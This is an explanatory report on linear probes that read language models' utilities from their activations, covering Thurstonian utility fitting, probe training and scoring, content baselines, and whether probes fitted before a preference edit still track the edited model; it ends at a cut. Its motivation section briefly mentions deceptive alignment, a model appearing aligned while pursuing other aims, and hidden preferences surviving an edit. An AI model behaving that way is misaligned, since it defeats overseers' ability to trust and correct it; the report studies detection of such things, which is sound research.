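# Linear probes that read a language model's utilities before and after its preferences are edited

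## The question and the terms it needs

A utility probe is a small statistical model that uses the internal numbers of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict how highly the language model ranks one described state of the world against others. Researchers fit each probe to one language model at one point in its training. Further training can change the ranking, and it is not obvious what the old probe measures after that.

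Suppose a researcher compares two outcomes, "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a pet parrot". An outcome here is a short text that describes a possible state of the world. The researcher puts both in a forced choice, a prompt that shows two options and allows only the answer A or B. Over many repetitions, with the order swapped half the time, the model nearly always picks the kayak. The researcher fits a probe on the model's internal state, and the probe also scores the kayak higher. The researcher then trains the model further until it nearly always picks the parrot, and runs the same probe without refitting it. Which outcome does the probe score higher now?

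If the parrot now scores higher, the probe has followed the change, and whatever it picks up inside the model moved together with the choices. If the kayak still scores higher, something in the model may still rank the two the old way although the answers no longer show it, or the probe may only ever have picked up some fact about kayaks and parrots that the training did not need to change. The scores may also have stopped tracking either ranking. A single pair cannot reveal this, because a probe whose scores have become random still gets one pair right half the time. Real tests therefore use hundreds of items or more.

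This report calls the further training a preference edit, the network before it the original model, and the network after it the edited model. Researchers fit an old probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the edited one, while they train a refitted probe from scratch on the edited model. Each probe is trained to predict an outcome's utility, a number that researchers get by fitting a Thurstonian model (a statistical model of noisy comparisons) to the forced choices, so that differences between utilities predict the answers. Saying that a model "prefers" the kayak means only that it reliably picks the kayak.

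The utility probe and the best-known utility edit come from the same paper. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) computed utilities from the forced choices of many language models and trained linear probes to predict those utilities from the models' internal states. They then fine-tuned one model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

### Why look inside at all

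Anyone with access to a model's weights can train it to output B for a given pair, and the next forced choice will look like a success whatever happened inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues say that they aim to reshape "the underlying preference structures", in contrast to methods that "modify surface behaviors". But their edit also trains responses, adjusting the model until its answers match a target distribution, which leaves open whether anything beneath the answers changed. More forced choices help somewhat, especially in wordings and situations that the training did not cover, but they are still answers. A measurement of internal states would be a different kind of evidence.

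In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as its trainers want while pursuing something else. Even without deception, a preference edit that leaves the old ranking intact somewhere in the network might not hold in a situation the training didn't cover.

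There is also a practical reason to ask whether a probe still works after a model's preferences are edited. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) suggest that utility probes, as far as they generalise, could be an efficient way to measure how models value things. (Their experiments concern choices between tasks to carry out, such as a maths problem or a piece of fiction, not between outcomes.) A fitted probe can score a new item in one pass through the model, instead of a long series of comparisons. That saving is lost if every round of training makes the probe inaccurate without any obvious sign.

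### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second step (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so a running total travels up through the stack, and researchers call this total the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the work of layer $\ell$ as

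$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The formula leaves out some rescaling between steps.

For these probes, an activation is the content of the stream at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each token in the outcome's text has an activation of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. The researcher's choice of token matters because attention in such models cannot draw on later tokens. The activation at "kayak" can reflect the preceding words "You receive a" but nothing that comes after "kayak".

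### The probe and its scores

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant. In the notation of Gilg and colleagues:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ the constant and $\hat{\mu}$ the predicted utility. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that give the smallest prediction errors on outcomes whose utilities the researchers already know. This does not change the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The method can be applied to any property with labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true statements from false ones with 94%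 accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and some preprocessing.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 adjustable parameters. With only 500 outcomes to fit, it can match almost any list of utilities exactly, even random numbers, so a perfect fit on the training items is uninformative. The relevant measure is decodability, which is how well the probe predicts the property on items not used to fit it.

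Whether a probe can decode information depends on the information's format as well as its presence. Alain and Bengio note that a network cannot gain information about its input from one layer to the next, yet their probes did better at deeper layers. They illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a dump of raw bytes, which contains more information but would not help a person escape in time. So a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

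A probe's success also has to be judged against a baseline, because even untrained layers can make a probe more accurate. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Two scores recur in this research. The first is the Pearson correlation between the probe's predictions $s_i$ and the utilities $u_i$:

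$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar{u})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar{u})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Adding ten to every prediction, or doubling them all, leaves $r$ unchanged. That suits utilities, which have no natural zero. It also means that a high $r$ on an edited model does not show that the old probe's raw scores still sit on the old scale.

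The other score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the item with the higher prediction is also the one the model picks. Guessing gives 50%. The two scores can differ widely. For example, suppose an asteroid strike has a utility of −6, ten dollars −1, a kayak 0 and a horse 1. A probe that predicts −6, 1, 0 and −1 ranks the last three in reverse order. Its pairwise accuracy is 50%, but its correlation is still 0.86 because it correctly places the asteroid far below the rest.

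Pairwise accuracy can mislead after an edit. If the training reverses one pair in five, a probe that still reproduces the old order perfectly will match the edited model's choices on 80% of pairs. A fairly high score against the new choices is therefore weak evidence that the probe's output has changed to reflect them.

### Base models, fine-tuning and LoRA

Language models go through several kinds of training, so "before the edit" needs a precise meaning. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on examples of requests and good replies, which produces an instruction-tuned model, and often train it again on pairs of replies with one marked as better. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) follows this order on a smaller scale. The researchers first trained base models on nearly 20,000 instruction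 examples, filtered to exclude anything relevant to the values under study, and then trained separate copies towards each of 49 values.

The filtering was sensible. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), ordinary instruction data already sets much of the stance a model expresses on topics such as immigration, even though its makers mostly want the model to follow instructions. Later training on preference pairs can add little. If a probe is fitted on a base model and then applied to an edited chatbot, its readings may therefore reflect both the training that made the model a chatbot and the edit itself. Mazeika and colleagues edited a model that was already instruction-tuned.

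All of these later stages are fine-tuning, which is further training that starts from the existing weights and uses far less data. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the result is not a neutral core with a removable filter on top. The edited model may therefore produce different activations for every text, including texts whose rank did not change, while a probe fitted before the edit still has weights suited to the old activations.

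Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) performs worse at another, because the two checkpoints may represent the same information along different directions. A probe can therefore fail on an edited model even if the model's utilities are still readable. Their point concerns long training runs, and a short preference edit presumably changes the directions less, though experiments would have to show how much less.

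Many edits use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is cheaper than adjusting every weight. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, the only parts that training changes. The rank is the length of their short side. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Removing the adapter (the $A$ and $B$ matrices) restores the original model exactly, which is convenient for before-and-after comparisons. It would be a mistake to infer that the old probe is safe because the original weights are frozen. With the adapter switched on, the activations come from $W'$.

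It is also unclear whether a result from LoRA fine-tuning carries over to full fine-tuning, or the reverse. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *LoRA Without Regret* that, in its experiments, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. A LoRA edit and a full fine-tuning edit could plausibly lead to the same choices but affect a probe trained before the edit differently.

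### Decodable and used

A probe is trained separately from the language model, after the model's own training is finished. Belinkov (2021) therefore asks whether the model uses the information that the probe finds, in *Probing Classifiers*, a standard critique of the method. The probe's accuracy cannot answer this, because later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may depend on something that merely correlates with the property. For example, if outcomes that mention large sums of money tend to have high utilities, a probe that in effect detects dollar amounts will score well even if nothing inside the model should be called a utility.

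*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this gap in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but those activations had no causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations for the same parts did influence the answer, although the probe could barely read the count from them.

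*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a language model's True/False answers by splitting its activations into many features and ranking them twice, by how strongly a probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer far more often than removing the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list. So a single probe can draw both on features that strongly affect the model's answer and on features that have little effect on it.

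The distinction between features that influence a model's choices and features that don't matters more when its preferences are edited. Training on choices puts pressure on the features that influence them and little on the rest. To the extent that an old probe relies on features that don't influence choices, it may keep producing the old ranking indefinitely, and a researcher could mistake this for a hidden preference that survived the edit. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's alignment or safety from probing results. They see probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

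The other means are interventions. In steering, researchers add the probe's direction $w$ to the activations as the model runs and see whether its choices shift. Gilg and colleagues use this test on their probes. Researchers can also subtract the part of each activation that lies along $w$. If the choices then change, the model was probably relying on something in that direction, though imperfect removal can damage other information too. If the choices stay the same, researchers can conclude little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The results of either test apply only to the network tested. A direction that steers the original model may do nothing in the edited one, so a causal claim about both requires running the intervention on both.

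## How forced choices become a utility for each outcome

A utility probe is trained on utilities that researchers have already computed, so errors in those utilities limit how well the probe can score. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models make forced choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, then computed utilities from the choices. They presented the two options as observations about the state of the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

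The model's answer doesn't bring about the outcome it chooses, so economists would call it a stated preference. A revealed preference comes from a choice with real consequences, as in *Social Priors* (2026), where the model picks one of two tasks and then has to complete it. Researchers can't make an asteroid strike or a fall in global poverty depend on the model's choice, so work on outcomes relies on stated preferences.

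### Asking the questions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one. Mazeika and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the same prompt can return A once and B the next time. They took ten answers with the kayak as Option A and ten with it as Option B, and used the share that favoured the kayak as the estimated probability that the model prefers it. When they varied the temperature on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the resulting utilities correlated above 0.99. The number of answers per prompt affected the utilities more than the temperature did.

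Swapping the order deals with a common quirk. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option came first. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$p(x \succ y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{A} \mid x \text{ listed first}) + P(\text{B} \mid x \text{ listed second})\right]$$

where $x \succ y$ means that the model prefers $x$ to $y$. For a model that always answers A, this is ½(1 + 0), or 50%, which the later fit treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that indifference is the right reading. GPT-4o stopped repeating A and chose by content when they raised the money to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers also predicted unseen choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

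A weak model might also answer A every time because it can't make the comparison, and averaging would still give 50%. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined whether more capable models make fewer circular choices. On professional tasks, the correlation between capability and circular choices was only −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once the analysis left out models that strongly favored one position. Weak models with a position habit may therefore have inflated the trend. It is worth checking an edited model for this habit before reading its 50% results as indifference.

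Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and 20 answers for each would take about 2.5 million prompts. Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. They started with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted provisional utilities. They then added pairs in batches of 500, refitting after each batch. They mainly added pairs whose outcomes had similar provisional utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are the most informative, because the model's choice between outcomes with very different utilities is already predictable. They tested the fit on randomly drawn pairs, because a test made up of close pairs would understate how well the utilities predict choices in general.

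### From choice probabilities to utilities

The Thurstonian model explains inconsistent answers by treating each outcome's utility as a quantity that varies from one answer to the next. It gives outcome $o$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. On each occasion the model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal. Its mean is $d = \mu(x)-\mu(y)$, and its standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$. The probability that the difference is above zero, as Mazeika and colleagues derive it, is

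$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and the parrot a mean of 0, and both variances are 1. The difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The model should pick the kayak with probability Φ(0.71), about 0.76, or in about 15 of 20 answers. A gap of 2 would raise the probability to 0.92. If the gap stayed at 1 but both variances rose to 4, the probability would fall to 0.64.

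The fitting procedure adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. Each outcome's mean $\mu(o)$ then serves as its utility.

Utilities cannot fit every pattern of choices well. If a model picks the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over a horse and the horse over the kayak, no three numbers can reproduce all three choices, and the best fit places them close together. Researchers therefore check fitted utilities on comparisons they held back from the fit. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that picked A or B at random.

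A simpler version of the model sets every variance to 1 and fits only the means. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used it to measure the side effects of fine-tuning on invented documents. They fitted it to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the network instead of sampling. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of fit, under the name Thurstone Case V, to 500 people, places, objects and ideas. Its prompt has the language model choose which of two items it feels "more positively about", so the resulting utilities differ slightly from preferences between states of the world.

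With the variances fixed, less consistent choices can only appear as means that are closer together. Nutter and colleagues measure consistency with a score called decisiveness, the average of $|2P(x \succ y)-1|$ over all pairs. It is 0 for a model that is indifferent between all items and 1 for a model that always makes the same choice on a given pair. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, directly on documents describing an AI system's odd habits, such as subtle self-promotion. The preferences they tested were meant to be unrelated to those habits, but decisiveness still fell from 0.65 to 0.33. For a pair with average decisiveness, the model went from choosing one item 83% of the time to choosing it 67% of the time, and the gap between the fitted means shrank from about 1.3 to 0.6.

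### A scale without a zero or a unit

Adding 10 to every mean leaves every predicted choice unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between two means. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes nothing either, since the factor of two cancels. In general, for any constant $k$ and any positive $c$,

$$\frac{(c\mu(x)+k)-(c\mu(y)+k)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma^2(x)+c^2\sigma^2(y)}}=\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}$$

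*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper on random choice, notes that choice probabilities in several standard models depend only on differences in utility. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a utility of 0 does not mean that a language model is neutral about an outcome, and a negative utility does not mean that it would rather the outcome didn't happen. Fixing the variances at 1 makes the unit the amount of noise in one outcome's utility, but that amount can change when the language model changes.

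Researchers therefore set the zero by convention. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, shift each model's utilities so that they average zero within each group of outcomes. *Social Priors* lets the model opt out of both tasks and sets the utility of opting out to zero. A LessWrong post, *do llms have stable preferences*, does the same with a related statistical model, following Anthropic's practice in its Claude 4 system card, to make ratings easier to compare across models. Setting the utility of opting out to zero gives the zero a meaning, but comparisons between two models then depend on the assumption that opting out is worth the same to both.

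For a preference edit, it follows that researchers need to elicit the original and the edited model's utilities separately, on the same outcomes. Pooling the answers in one fit would produce a compromise ranking that belongs to neither model. The two sets then need a common scale. A simple way is to subtract each set's average and divide by its standard deviation:

$$z(o)=\frac{\mu(o)-\bar{\mu}}{s_\mu}$$

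The Pearson correlation does this implicitly.

Standardising also hides some real changes. Suppose all variances are fixed at 1 and an edit halves every gap between utilities, reducing the kayak's lead over the parrot from 2 to 1. The model would then pick the kayak 76% of the time instead of 92%, but the standardised utilities would not change. Reporting decisiveness as well would show the difference. Centring can also mislead. If an edit raises the utilities of 50 outcomes and leaves the choices among the other 450 unchanged, the average rises and those 450 all appear to have lost value.

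Mazeika and colleagues point out that an outcome is good or bad news only relative to what a model already believes. If a model already believed that cancer had been cured, reading this would be no news, and the utility might be low. They saw little distortion from this in practice when comparing different models. But training that changes a model's factual beliefs could still shift its utilities without changing what it would prefer given the same beliefs.

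### Checks on wording and context

If small changes of wording reshuffled the ranking, a probe would have no stable target. Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini again with varied prompts and correlated the results. They translated the prompts into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They also introduced typing errors and odd capitals, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. Correlations stayed high throughout. They used randomly generated utilities as a baseline to show that such agreement isn't automatic.

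They also asked the question after long stretches of a software bug-fixing task. As they revealed more of the task in ten steps, the utilities of seven sampled outcomes barely changed.

The utilities do change when the prompt gives the model a reason to answer differently, so the measurement isn't simply insensitive. When a model was told to answer as a named politician, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. However, the checks on wording and context covered two closely related models, and neither had had its preferences edited, so an edited model needs its own checks.

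### Whether utilities drive behaviour

Utilities that stay similar when the questions are reworded might still predict only the answers to forced-choice questions. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether such utilities also work as incentives. They elicited utilities from seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, for outcomes in four groups: people of various religions saved, animals saved, people of various countries saved, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

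Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promise.

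Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The judges could detect better work, since text written with a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against text from the same prompt without it, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also responded to the promised consequence, since promising a harmful one reduced the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt that promised nothing.

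Zhou and Ackerman looked for other explanations. Larger utility gaps did not reliably produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. The models also had room to improve, since their texts for preferred outcomes were no better than those from the ordinary prompt, and the exhortation had produced clearly better texts than that prompt. The comparison was limited because in three of the four groups even the low-ranked outcome was a rescue, such as saving a single cockroach, so the contrast was between a good result and a better one. The policies were less uniformly benign, and several models ranked a nationwide abortion ban near the bottom, but a wider gap brought no significant gain there either.

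Mazeika and colleagues have a result that points the other way. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and compared each free-text answer with the model's utilities for the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, and smaller ones did so less often. (For the 8-billion-parameter model in the citizens' assembly experiment, the share was 36.6% before the edit and somewhat lower after it.)

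These findings are compatible. Naming a painting still states a preference, though in a looser format than choosing A or B, while writing a better essay takes effort. Utilities may predict what a model selects or recommends without affecting how hard it works. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

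However, the dividing line is not that clear. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a multi-step task that earned a donation depended on who would receive it, and persistence looks much like effort. Choices can also differ from elicited preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to elicitation answers and used them to predict moves in the last round of economic games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model secured for itself. A probe trained on forced-choice utilities could therefore predict those utilities accurately and still mislead about what the model does when it has something to gain.

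## How the probe is trained and scored

Researchers have trained utility probes in two ways. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a probe directly to the model's forced choices, so the probe's outputs are the utilities. Gilg and colleagues first computed a utility for each item from the model's choices, then trained a probe to predict those utilities. In both designs the language model reads one item at a time, so the activation cannot contain information about the option it is compared with.

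### Training on the choices

Mazeika and colleagues gave the language model each outcome on its own and recorded the activation. From that activation, a linear map predicts the two quantities that the Thurstonian model needs, a mean and a variance. With $h_o$ for the activation of outcome $o$, such a probe can take the form

$$\mu(o) = w^\top h_o + b, \qquad \log \sigma^2(o) = v^\top h_o + c$$

Taking the logarithm is a common way to keep the variance positive, though Mazeika and colleagues do not specify theirs. Nor do they write out the quantity that training minimises. The standard one for data of this kind is the cross-entropy:

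$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \left[\, p_{xy}\log \hat{P}_{xy} + (1-p_{xy})\log(1-\hat{P}_{xy}) \,\right]$$

Here $p_{xy}$ is the share of answers in which the model picked $x$ over $y$, and $\hat{P}_{xy}$ is the probability the Thurstonian formula gives from the predicted means and variances.

Suppose the model picked the kayak over the parrot in 15 of 20 answers. A probe that predicts a mean of 1 for the kayak and 0 for the parrot, with both variances at 1, gives the kayak a 0.76 probability of being picked, and the pair adds 0.56 to the loss. With the two means swapped, the probability is 0.24 and the pair adds 1.14. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all pairs. The constant $b$ does not affect the loss because it cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

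The ordinary Thurstonian fit gives each of the 500 outcomes its own mean and variance. The probe has to produce all of them from one shared set of weights, so it can match the ordinary fit only if utility is close to a linear function of the activation. Mazeika and colleagues scored both methods by pairwise accuracy on test comparisons, and in larger models the probe's accuracy came close to that of the ordinary fit.

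This design needs only the choices and one activation per outcome. An outcome that appears in few comparisons still helps train the probe, because all outcomes share the same weights. Extreme outcomes also have limited influence. Once the probe gives a 99% chance that the model prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike, raising that to 99.9% lowers the loss by less than 0.01, so training does little to get the size of the gap right.

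### Training on fitted utilities

Gilg and colleagues' scores below are all for tasks the model could perform, not outcomes. Their prompt shows the model two tasks and tells it to choose one and complete it, so the model starts on the task it picks.

The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from five public datasets, which include real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to set the regularization penalty, and tested the probe on the remaining 1,000. The test utilities came from a separate round of choices, so random errors in the training utilities could not carry over into the test utilities.

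The probe minimises the ridge regression objective

$$\sum_{i} \left(\mu_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the utility already fitted for task $i$. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights by an amount that $\alpha$ sets. Without a penalty the fit would be worthless, because an activation in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 5,376 entries, more than the number of training tasks.

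The penalty does not shrink all weights equally. Take a direction in which the centred training activations have a total sum of squares $\lambda$, and suppose it is one of their principal components (the uncorrelated directions into which their variation can be split). Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight along it by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha}$$

The penalty leaves 91% of the weight when $\lambda$ is ten times $\alpha$, and 9% when $\lambda$ is a tenth of $\alpha$. A ridge probe therefore depends mostly on directions in which the activations vary a lot from task to task, and it may nearly ignore a direction with little variation even if that direction predicts utility well. On Gemma, the choice of penalty made little difference. The correlation on validation tasks was 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 at three values of $\alpha$ from 1,000 to about 21,500.

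For Gemma, the activation comes from the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, so attention can draw on the whole task. Averaging over all the task's tokens gave a visibly worse probe. For Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger open model from Alibaba, Gilg and colleagues used the last token before the reply begins, which worked slightly better for that model. They also chose the layer using held-out data.

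On test tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. A straight-line fit to the predictions therefore accounts for about 75% and 89% of the variation in utility, the squares of those correlations.

A probe on outcomes may not do as well as one on task prompts. At the end of a task prompt, the model is about to respond, and if the request is harmful, its activations may already indicate a refusal. Since Gemma ranks harmful requests near the bottom, a direction that anticipates refusal would predict low utility quite well. An outcome like "You receive a kayak" contains no request to refuse, so the probe may lack this signal.

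### What the utilities allow

A probe trained on fitted utilities inherits their errors. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier LessWrong post on the same project, gives some idea of the size of these errors. It used about 15 comparisons per task on Gemma, and when the author repeated the measurement with new random seeds, the new utilities correlated at 0.94 with the old ones. If the errors in the two rounds are independent and of similar size, even predictions that matched the true utilities exactly would correlate with the measured ones at only about $\sqrt{0.94}$, or 0.97.

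The ceiling on pairwise accuracy is about 87%, the share of Gemma's choices that its own fitted utilities agreed with. The probe agreed with 77%, so it recovered 27 of the roughly 37 percentage points between guessing (50%) and the ceiling.

On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the same procedure gave a correlation of 0.915 overall but did poorly on safety-related topics. The model had refused around 35% of the time when the options included harmful requests, which probably distorted the fitted utilities. Surprisingly, the probe predicted those topics better when its training data left them out. Squared error weights every fitted utility equally, so badly measured items can make a probe worse.

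The choice of objective may matter less than the quality of the data. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) compared two similar objectives on a different problem, predicting which of two replies a person had marked as better. The probes used activations from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs its layers four times for each token, as it read pairs of conversations that differed only in the final reply. Kirin trained one linear probe on the difference between the two activations in each pair. Kirin trained the other to label single replies as chosen or rejected, then ranked the two replies in each pair by their scores. The first probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs and the second in 60.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

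The result is less surprising once the arithmetic is written out:

$$w^\top(h_A - h_B) = w^\top h_A - w^\top h_B$$

Applying a linear probe to the difference between two replies' activations is equivalent to scoring each reply and subtracting the scores. The means in the probe that Mazeika and colleagues trained on choices are subtracted in the same way. A linear probe trained on pairs therefore still scores each option separately. However, Kirin's labels were human verdicts, not utilities fitted to a model's own choices, so the near-tie is only weak evidence about how the two utility-probe designs compare.

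### How much the content gives away

A utility probe can score fairly well by detecting content alone. Gemma strongly prefers maths and fiction and avoids harmful requests, so a probe that in effect detects maths problems will get some of the ranking right. If differences between topics accounted for half of the variance in utility, a probe that recognised only the topic would reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71.

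Gilg and colleagues used a text-encoder baseline to test how well the content of the tasks alone predicts Gemma's utilities. They passed the same tasks through Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into vectors, and trained a linear probe on those vectors to predict those utilities. The encoder plays no part in Gemma's choices, so its probe can predict Gemma's utilities only from the text and from regularities in how such texts are valued.

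Probes on the language models' own activations score higher than this baseline on both correlation and pairwise accuracy, for Gemma and for Qwen. Gilg and colleagues plot the baseline's scores without stating the numbers, but the earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, and the discussion below it allow a rough estimate. The write-up first used an encoder with only 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on topics absent from training, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations and 0.63 for those of Gemma's base model. A reader objected that such a small encoder did not make for a fair comparison. The author agreed, switched to Qwen3 embeddings and reported that they scored almost as high as the base model.

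That would put the stronger baseline somewhat below 0.63. Changing the encoder closed more than half of the apparent gap between content and valuation, and a better encoder might close more. Gemma has over three times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter encoder, so part of the remaining gap could reflect a better understanding of the text. The author acknowledged that the comparison with the base model has a similar weakness, because instruction training may simply teach a model to gather information at the boundary between turns, where the probe reads.

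The reader suggested a sharper test, which uses the activations of two models with different preferences to predict both models' utilities. If each model's activations predict its own utilities best, general reading skill is a poor explanation for the probe's accuracy. The author replied that models tend to have similar preferences, which makes the test hard to interpret unless the two models differ enough. An edited model and its original might be such a pair, since they share nearly everything except the preferences that the edit changed.

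As Gilg and colleagues concede, a narrow win over the baseline can also understate how much information the activations contain, because the encoder's probe is trained on the same utilities and can pick up the encoder's own evaluative features. The encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than their own probe did when both read the end of the user's message. But it failed to reproduce one of the reversals their probe showed when a prompt changed Gemma's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report no text-encoder baseline for outcomes, so we don't know how much of their probe's accuracy could come from the wording of the outcomes.

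### Holding out a whole topic

Gilg and colleagues also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13, predicted utilities for the omitted one, and repeated this until each topic had been left out. A probe that had only learned which topics the model prefers would have no basis for predicting utilities in the omitted topic. The correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen, and the probe's lead over the text encoder grew.

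This is good evidence that the probe isn't just a topic detector, but it doesn't fully rule out an effect of content, because topics overlap. When harmful requests are left out, for example, the training data still contains security and legal tasks, some of which are similar to harmful requests. A feature such as dangerous wording can carry over from those tasks to the held-out requests.

A further experiment on Gemma shows why the ordinary test score is not enough. Gilg and colleagues took the probe's direction, scaled to length one as $\hat{w}$, and removed it from every activation:

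$$h' = h - (\hat{w}^\top h)\,\hat{w}$$

After removing the original probe's direction from the activations, the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated the process. The later probes were almost as accurate as the original on new tasks from familiar topics, but accuracy on held-out topics collapsed after the first removal. The activations therefore contain several directions that predict utility about equally well on familiar topics, but nearly all of the ability to predict it on unfamiliar topics comes from the original probe's direction.

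Gilg and colleagues conclude that the later directions encode quirks of particular topics. That may not be true of the second direction, which tracked the utilities of other personas almost as well as the first. The result matters for reusing a probe after an edit, because two probes trained before the edit could have the same test score but quite different directions, and the edit could disturb only one of them.

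### When training and test data share items

The probe must be tested on outcomes that were not in its training data, and this is easy to get wrong with choice data. In the 8,965 pairs that Mazeika and colleagues queried, each outcome appeared about 36 times, so if a researcher sets aside a random tenth of the pairs for testing, almost every outcome in them will also appear in dozens of training pairs.

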